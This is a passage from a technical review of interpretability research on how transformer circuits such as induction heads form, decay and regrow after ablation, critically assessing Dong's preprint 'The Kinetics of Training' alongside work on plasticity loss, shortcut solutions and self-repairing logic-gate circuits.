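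The trained network may also have fewer heads available. Any of the eight second-layer heads in Singh and colleagues' untrained network could become an induction head, but a head in a trained language model may have to stop doing something the model still needs. Networks can also become less able to learn as training continues.

How much the other heads change after one is blocked also depends on how much error remains. If a researcher blocks Head 3 from the start of training, the other heads have the whole task to learn, whereas removing it at the end leaves them little error to correct. The other heads can therefore learn to do all of Head 3's job when it is blocked throughout training, yet change very little when it is removed late.

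## Evidence from controlled rebuilding of circuits part by part

A researcher can build some of a circuit first and time how long training takes to add the rest, instead of blocking a part from the start. Nearly all the evidence of this kind comes from Dong's "The Kinetics of Training" (July 2026), a single-author preprint. No replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. Dong lists predictions that failed and says the scripts and data have been released, so others could check the work. Many of the results rest on only two to eight runs.

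### Timing the missing parts

Dong's main task is parity. The network reads a sequence of random ones and zeros. At certain points, it has to determine whether $K$ particular slots among the last few contain an odd or even number of ones, ignoring the other slots as distractors. Each relevant slot counts as one part, since the network does no better than chance until it reads all $K$.

Dong began with the comparison network described earlier, which could produce answers but had none of the parts. Training then added one slot at a time. Each stage ran until accuracy reached 0.9 on three checks in a row, then continued for 500 more steps. Dong saved a copy after every stage, gave these partly built networks a task that needed more slots, and recorded when each first reached an accuracy of 0.75.

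The table shows the results when three parts were missing. The last column is a calculation that assumes a five-slot window, which the main experiment seems to have used.

| Parts in the full circuit | Parts already built | Median steps to add the other three | Ways to choose three of the unused slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4,550 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 6,225 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 5,412 | 1 |

The five-part circuit should have taken much longer than the three-part one if the wait depended on the size of the whole circuit. Total size clearly mattered when networks started with no parts, as the wait rose about 13-fold from the smallest circuits to the largest. But the wait didn't rise steadily with size when three parts were missing, and the median waits differed by a factor of at most 1.34 when four were missing. The wait also didn't grow by an equal amount for each missing part, which it would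 have done if training added parts one by one at a constant pace.

The intervals around these medians are wide. For three missing parts, the 95% intervals of all three medians include the whole range from 1,275 to 8,050 steps. True medians of 3,500 steps for the three-part circuit and 7,875 for the five-part circuit, more than twice as many, would both fall within that range. The data are therefore evidence against a steep effect of total size, but not against a modest one.

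The last column of the table shows another problem. A network with two of five slots already in use has only one possible set of three left to find, while a network starting from nothing has ten. This should make the larger circuit easier to finish, which could hide a disadvantage of size. When Dong widened the window from five slots to six, the extra wait for one more missing part rose from 2.1-fold to 3.9-fold, so distractors clearly affect the wait. Repeating the comparison with the same number of unused slots in every network would remove the problem.

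### Existing parts can decay during the wait

Dong usually mixed in questions that used the parts already built. Without these questions, those parts decayed, and the longer the wait, the more they decayed. But the same questions slowed down networks that had only one part, so Dong used different mixes for different cases. Even then, the medians varied by a factor of up to 1.86 when few parts were missing. Choosing the mixes after seeing these problems makes it easier to get a favourable result than using a single fixed procedure.

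In a related test, Dong measured how much continued training a circuit needs to persist once it has formed. Dong trained small networks on parity alongside 24 copying tasks, then cut parity's share of the training data. All eight parity circuits lasted 30,000 steps at a share of 2%. Five lasted at 0.5%, two at 0.1% and none at zero, where parity accuracy fell to chance within 200 steps.

Retraining could therefore remove more of an ablated circuit before repairing any of it. If a network loses its induction head and then trains on text with almost no repetition, it might also lose the previous-token head's function. In a real language model, that head may serve other purposes, so the loss could be slower than in these small networks.

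Dong built all these partial circuits by adding parts and never removed a part from a complete circuit. The parts left in a damaged circuit have adapted to the one they lost, which may make them easier or harder to combine with a replacement than parts that were never in a complete circuit.

### Luck in the time a circuit takes to form

Dong also tested the waiting-time law's prediction that recovery times vary widely. The network had to add earlier tokens, and Dong did 60 runs at each of several difficulty levels. When the task was easy, the standard deviation of the recovery times was only 7% of the mean. At the two hardest levels, the spread was close to what pure chance would produce once an initial delay was subtracted.

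This agrees with the law, but each run seems to have started from different random weights, so the spread could also come from better and worse starting points. Dong does cite similar earlier work in which the spread nearly disappeared when every step used the full dataset, which suggests that random differences between batches contribute.

### The cost of regeneration

Dong's closest figure to an ablate-and-retrain result is a per-part cost of 0.47 to 0.62 "from regeneration" in real models, which the preprint mentions only in a single phrase. Under the law, this means each missing part multiplies the wait by 1.6 to 1.9.

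"The Kinetics of Training" doesn't describe the experiment behind these numbers. It omits the model, which heads were removed, whether they stayed disabled, how long retraining lasted and how many runs there were. Dong's earlier manuscript, *Circuits Crystallize* (2026), mentions regeneration in its subtitle and may contain the design and data. Without those details, the range is weak evidence about regrowth. It could reflect new heads taking over, or the original heads relearning their roles after being zeroed only at the start.

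Dong gives two other estimates for real models. The first, 0.23, comes from the time between the appearance of a circuit's first part and the complete circuit. The second, about 1.0, comes from earlier experiments that controlled the number of parts. At these values, each additional part makes the wait 1.3 or 2.7 times as long, respectively. Dong expects the value to vary with the circuit and the training conditions. That may be right, but it means almost any modest value from a new ablation experiment would be consistent with the theory.

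In another of Dong's experiments, adding random noise to the weights of Pythia models destroyed induction but left the previous-token head working, at three model sizes. That head withstood 5.3 to 6.4 times as much noise as the induction head. Retraining these damaged models would be a practical way to measure how quickly induction returns when one of its two parts survives, though the damaged induction head could itself recover unless the researcher also disabled it. The preprint reports no such retraining.

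### Necessary heads in young Pythia models

Dong also looked for jointly necessary parts in real language models, using ablation without retraining. Dong tested seven abilities, including copying, IOI, the greater-than task and subject-verb agreement. The tests used Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, at five checkpoints between 1,000 and 16,000 training steps. Dong reports 120 combinations, although three models, five checkpoints and seven abilities make 105.

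The main result comes from 32 of these combinations, in which the ability was present and at least two heads were individually necessary. Removing one necessary head left a median of 17% of the ability, while removing a random head outside the circuit left 100%. Dong compared this with a partial-credit model, in which each of $K$ parts contributes an equal share and losing one leaves

$$1 - \frac{1}{K}$$

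For circuits with two to six parts, that is 50% to 83%. All 32 results were lower.

The way Dong selected the combinations explains much of this result. A head counts as necessary only if ablating it destroys the ability, so a large loss is part of the definition. The preprint doesn't give a numerical cut-off, but if a head qualified whenever less than half of the ability remained, all 32 results would automatically fall below the partial-credit prediction, which is never less than 50%.

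Requiring two necessary heads also excludes the cases that would best support redundancy. If an ability has spare copies at every stage, no single head is necessary, so the combination is excluded. Dong doesn't report how many of the excluded combinations had such spare copies and how many lacked the ability.

The choice of checkpoints favours the same outcome. Pythia models train for 143,000 steps, so the latest checkpoint in the test comes about 11% of the way through training. Dong chose this period because single ablations stop identifying a circuit's parts once copies develop. That makes sense for counting the parts of a new circuit, but the 17% figure doesn't describe fully trained models.

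The reported odds, about two in ten billion, also overstate the evidence, because they were calculated as if the 32 results were independent, when many come from the same model at different times. Twenty-two of the 32 combinations met Dong's stricter criterion, which required that no more than 25% of the ability remain and that the random control keep at least 80%. Six of the 32 qualified only when Dong used the margin between right and wrong answers instead of accuracy, which had reached its maximum.

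The random controls are more informative because they show that the damage depends on which head is removed. Together with the selected cases, they establish that several abilities in young models each depend on more than one indispensable head, but they can't show how common this is.

### Copies that appear later in training

Dong's results for copying, described earlier, are easier to interpret because they include late checkpoints. Soon after copying appeared, the smallest model had two heads that were each necessary for it, while the finished models with 410 million and one billion parameters had none. In large or late models, three heads had to be removed together to destroy the ability. Dong concludes that the ability had spread into interchangeable copies.

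This comparison runs from small models early in training to large models late in training, so model size and training time change together. It supports the claim that redundancy grows overall, but doesn't show how much each factor contributes. It also doesn't show whether the three heads all do the same job. Two could be copies of one part while the third helps another method.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports a separate search of Pythia-1B, one of the two models in which Dong found no necessary head. The search found a group of induction heads that doesn't overlap with the previous-token heads mentioned earlier, and ablating this group also cut accuracy on the synthetic task to nearly zero. Accuracy was low to begin with, but the result still suggests that each stage of the circuit can contain spare heads while the model needs both stages.

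Wang found a similar pattern in four models, including two from the Pythia family. Removing either the five strongest induction heads or the rest of the community of heads around them did substantial damage. The damage from these two separate removals added up to far more than the damage from removing both groups together. If the groups were simple copies of each other, it would have added up to less, so they seem to depend on each other.

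How long a model has trained before ablation may affect retraining as much as which head is removed. Removing the induction head from an early Pythia checkpoint should leave a deficit for retraining to repair, but removing it from a late checkpoint may not. Running the experiment on both checkpoints, with the same retraining data and learning rate, would show whether recovery becomes faster as copies of the head accumulate.

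### When a new circuit no longer forms

A network can have the right data and still fail to build a circuit. Dong trained 70-million-parameter networks with the Pythia design on ordinary text before adding passages of repeated tokens. With no extra wait, induction formed about 506 steps after the repetition began. It took 1,108 steps after a wait of 600 steps on ordinary text, and 1,115 after a wait of 1,200. After a wait of 3,600, it didn't form within the next 4,400 steps. The loss on held-out text fell smoothly throughout the wait, so this standard measure of progress didn't reveal that the network was becoming less able to learn.

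Induction didn't form when repeated passages made up 60% to 69% of the training data, but it formed in two of three runs at 71% and in both runs at 72% or more.

To find out which weights were responsible, Dong reset different parts of the attention heads before adding the repetition. Six runs of each version gave a clear result.

| Weights reset | Runs in which induction formed |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 6 |
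| Queries and keys | 6 of 6 |
| Values and outputs | 0 of 6 |
| All attention weights | 6 of 6 |

Queries and keys determine where a head attends, and the heads' attention had become more concentrated during the wait. The mathematics of attention shows why this could slow learning. If $s_j$ is the score a head gives to position $j$ before scaling, and $a_j$ is the resulting attention weight, then the gradient of the loss $L$ is

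$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = a_j\left(\ell_j - \sum_k a_k \ell_k\right)$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the amount by which more attention to position $j$ would change the loss. The factor $a_j$ means that a head learns slowly about positions that get little of its attention. If its attention to a useful position falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the gradient is about a hundred times smaller, other things being equal. Resetting the queries and keys spreads the attention out again, while resetting the values leaves it unchanged.

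Dong repeated the test in a small network with 32 heads that first learnt 24 copying skills. The number of heads not yet committed to a skill fell from 32 to 5 over 16,000 steps. In networks that had trained for 40,000 steps, resetting the queries and keys cut the median time to learn the new task from 4,500 steps to 1,050. Resetting the values and outputs raised it to 7,900. Five of the six networks without a reset eventually learnt the task, so the earlier training slowed their learning but did not prevent it.

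The reset probably makes the networks worse at predicting other text, because it also erases attention patterns they had learnt for that text. Dong doesn't report how much worse they became, so the 6 of 6 result doesn't show that the repair is worth making.

### Why new heads had to come in pairs

Dong also added new heads to the networks that could no longer form induction. When the heads were added to both layers of the circuit, induction sometimes formed within 200 to 500 steps, with a success rate of about 15% per pair. When they were added to only one layer, it did not form in any of the six attempts.

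Dong interprets this as what a two-layer circuit requires. However, the preprint also reports that the existing previous-token head kept growing stronger during the wait. On the compositional account, a new second-layer head should have been able to connect to that head without another new first-layer head.

The old head may have written its information in a form that a new head couldn't easily learn to read, much as the transplanted first layers did in the experiments by Singh and colleagues. The six failures could also be partly bad luck. If each attempt added a single head with the same 15% chance of success, all six would fail about 38% of the time. The preprint doesn't give the number of heads in each attempt, so the strength of this result is hard to judge. The result matters because a network that loses its induction head must also connect a new head to an old previous-token head.

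These failures concern a circuit that had never formed, whereas an ablated network once had the complete circuit. Dong makes the same distinction. The surviving parts of an ablated circuit may make repair easier, but repair still requires a head that can change its role, so a shortage of such heads could block it too. For example, Schallon's idle heads in BLOOM recovered only after a reset, although that reset changed their values as well as their queries and keys.

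After a failed repair, a researcher could test for this shortage by resetting the queries and keys of a few heads outside the damaged circuit and retraining again. If the ability then returned, the original failure would more likely be due to a lack of available heads than to a lack of data or surviving structure. Applying the same reset to an undamaged network would show how much the procedure reduces ordinary performance.

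Independent work supports the general phenomenon, though not Dong's explanation in terms of circuits. *Plasticity Loss in Continual Learning*, a research page from the AI company Zyphra, describes transformers with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting embeddings, that became worse at learning after long training on a changing mix of languages. Zyphra reports that larger models keep their ability to learn for longer, but by less than their extra size would suggest, and that the loss also occurs when the training data doesn't change. Dong's preprint gives a limit of about 3,200 steps for the 70-million-parameter model but only minimum values, of 6,000 and 8,000 steps, for the two larger models, so its figures can't confirm or contradict Zyphra's scaling result.

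### Right answers from a shorter method

A network can regain its accuracy without rebuilding the original circuit, for example by using the two-token shortcut described earlier in Dong's summing task. The table compares how long networks took to reach the target score with the share of their accuracy they kept at positions where the shortcut fails.

| Tokens in the intended sum | Steps to reach the target | Accuracy kept where the shortcut fails |
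|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 94% |
| 3 | 1,738 | 11% |
| 4 | 1,175 | 3% |
| 5 | 938 | 3% |
| 6 | 962 | 3% |

Networks learnt the four-token task faster than the three-token one, so Dong checked whether they were using a method other than the intended sum. None of the eight runs showed the networks learning a partial sum on the way, which was the first explanation considered. Dong then found a shortcut by testing positions where it and the intended sum give different answers. On the four-token task, accuracy at these positions was 0.015, about the 0.016 expected from guessing, so the networks had reached the target without learning the intended sum.

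The time stops rising at three tokens because the shortcut doesn't get any harder with more tokens. Dong estimates that learning the true six-token sum would have taken about 300,000 steps, but that figure relies on the same faulty comparison as the withdrawn estimate of $\beta$. The accuracy test doesn't depend on that comparison.

These networks were learning the task for the first time, with all their components intact. An ablated network may be even more likely to learn a shortcut if the original method needs a part that is hard to replace. A fast recovery could then look like evidence of surviving structure when the network had only learned an easier method.

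Dong ran into this problem in two other designs. In one, a network meant to combine several tokens copied a single one instead. In the other, the correct outputs fell into repeating cycles that the network could follow without doing the intended computation. Dong recommends looking for such relations between nearby answers before training, and reporting accuracy separately for cases where the intended method and the shortcut give different answers. These cases may be harder to find in a language model, because researchers don't know all the methods that would produce the right token.

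### Digital circuits that repair themselves differently

A repair can also restore a function exactly while leaving the circuit in a new arrangement. Barylli, Béna and colleagues studied this in simulated circuits of logic gates in *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026). Each gate had four inputs and a 16-entry table that set its output for each combination of ones and zeros. The wires were fixed, so repair changed only the tables. The main circuits had 240 gates in three hidden layers and performed small tasks such as adding two 6-bit numbers.

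A separate transformer makes the repairs. At each step, it updates every gate's table using information from the gates wired to that gate. Barylli and colleagues trained this transformer in advance to assemble and repair circuits, so it had learnt a general repair procedure. An ordinary language model has not been trained to repair itself after a researcher removes one of its heads.

The experiments used two kinds of damage, reversible and permanent, which correspond loosely to initial zeroing and permanent ablation. After reversible damage, the corrupted tables could change again, and the trained system restored more than 99.99% of output bits on an addition task, even when the damage was up to five times as large as in its training. After permanent damage, the faulty gates stayed stuck, so the system could recover only by changing the remaining gates. It reached about 97% accuracy when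 10% of the gates failed at once. Ordinary gradient descent on the tables recovered more fully.

After reversible damage, the original tables were still a possible solution, but the trained system consistently produced different ones that worked equally well. Barylli and colleagues repeatedly damaged and repaired circuits, starting each round from the previous repair, and mapped 50,000 working configurations. The trained system's configurations formed several separate clusters, while those from gradient descent stayed in a single cluster around the original circuit.

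Circuits with different tables can perform the same computation. For example, a repair could swap the 0s and 1s in one gate's output and adjust the tables of the gates that read it to match. Many entries would change, but the circuit would perform the same steps. Some entries may also be for input combinations that never occur, so changing them would have no effect. The clusters show that many configurations can produce the same function, but Barylli and colleagues didn't test whether those configurations use different methods of addition.

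Gradient descent is the closer comparison for retraining a damaged language model. It tends to stay near the original circuit, much as most of the original heads in GPT-2 small resumed their roles when the model recovered from training on wrong names. In both cases, the damaged components could change back. Permanent damage prevents this, and Barylli and colleagues mapped the clusters only for reversible damage.
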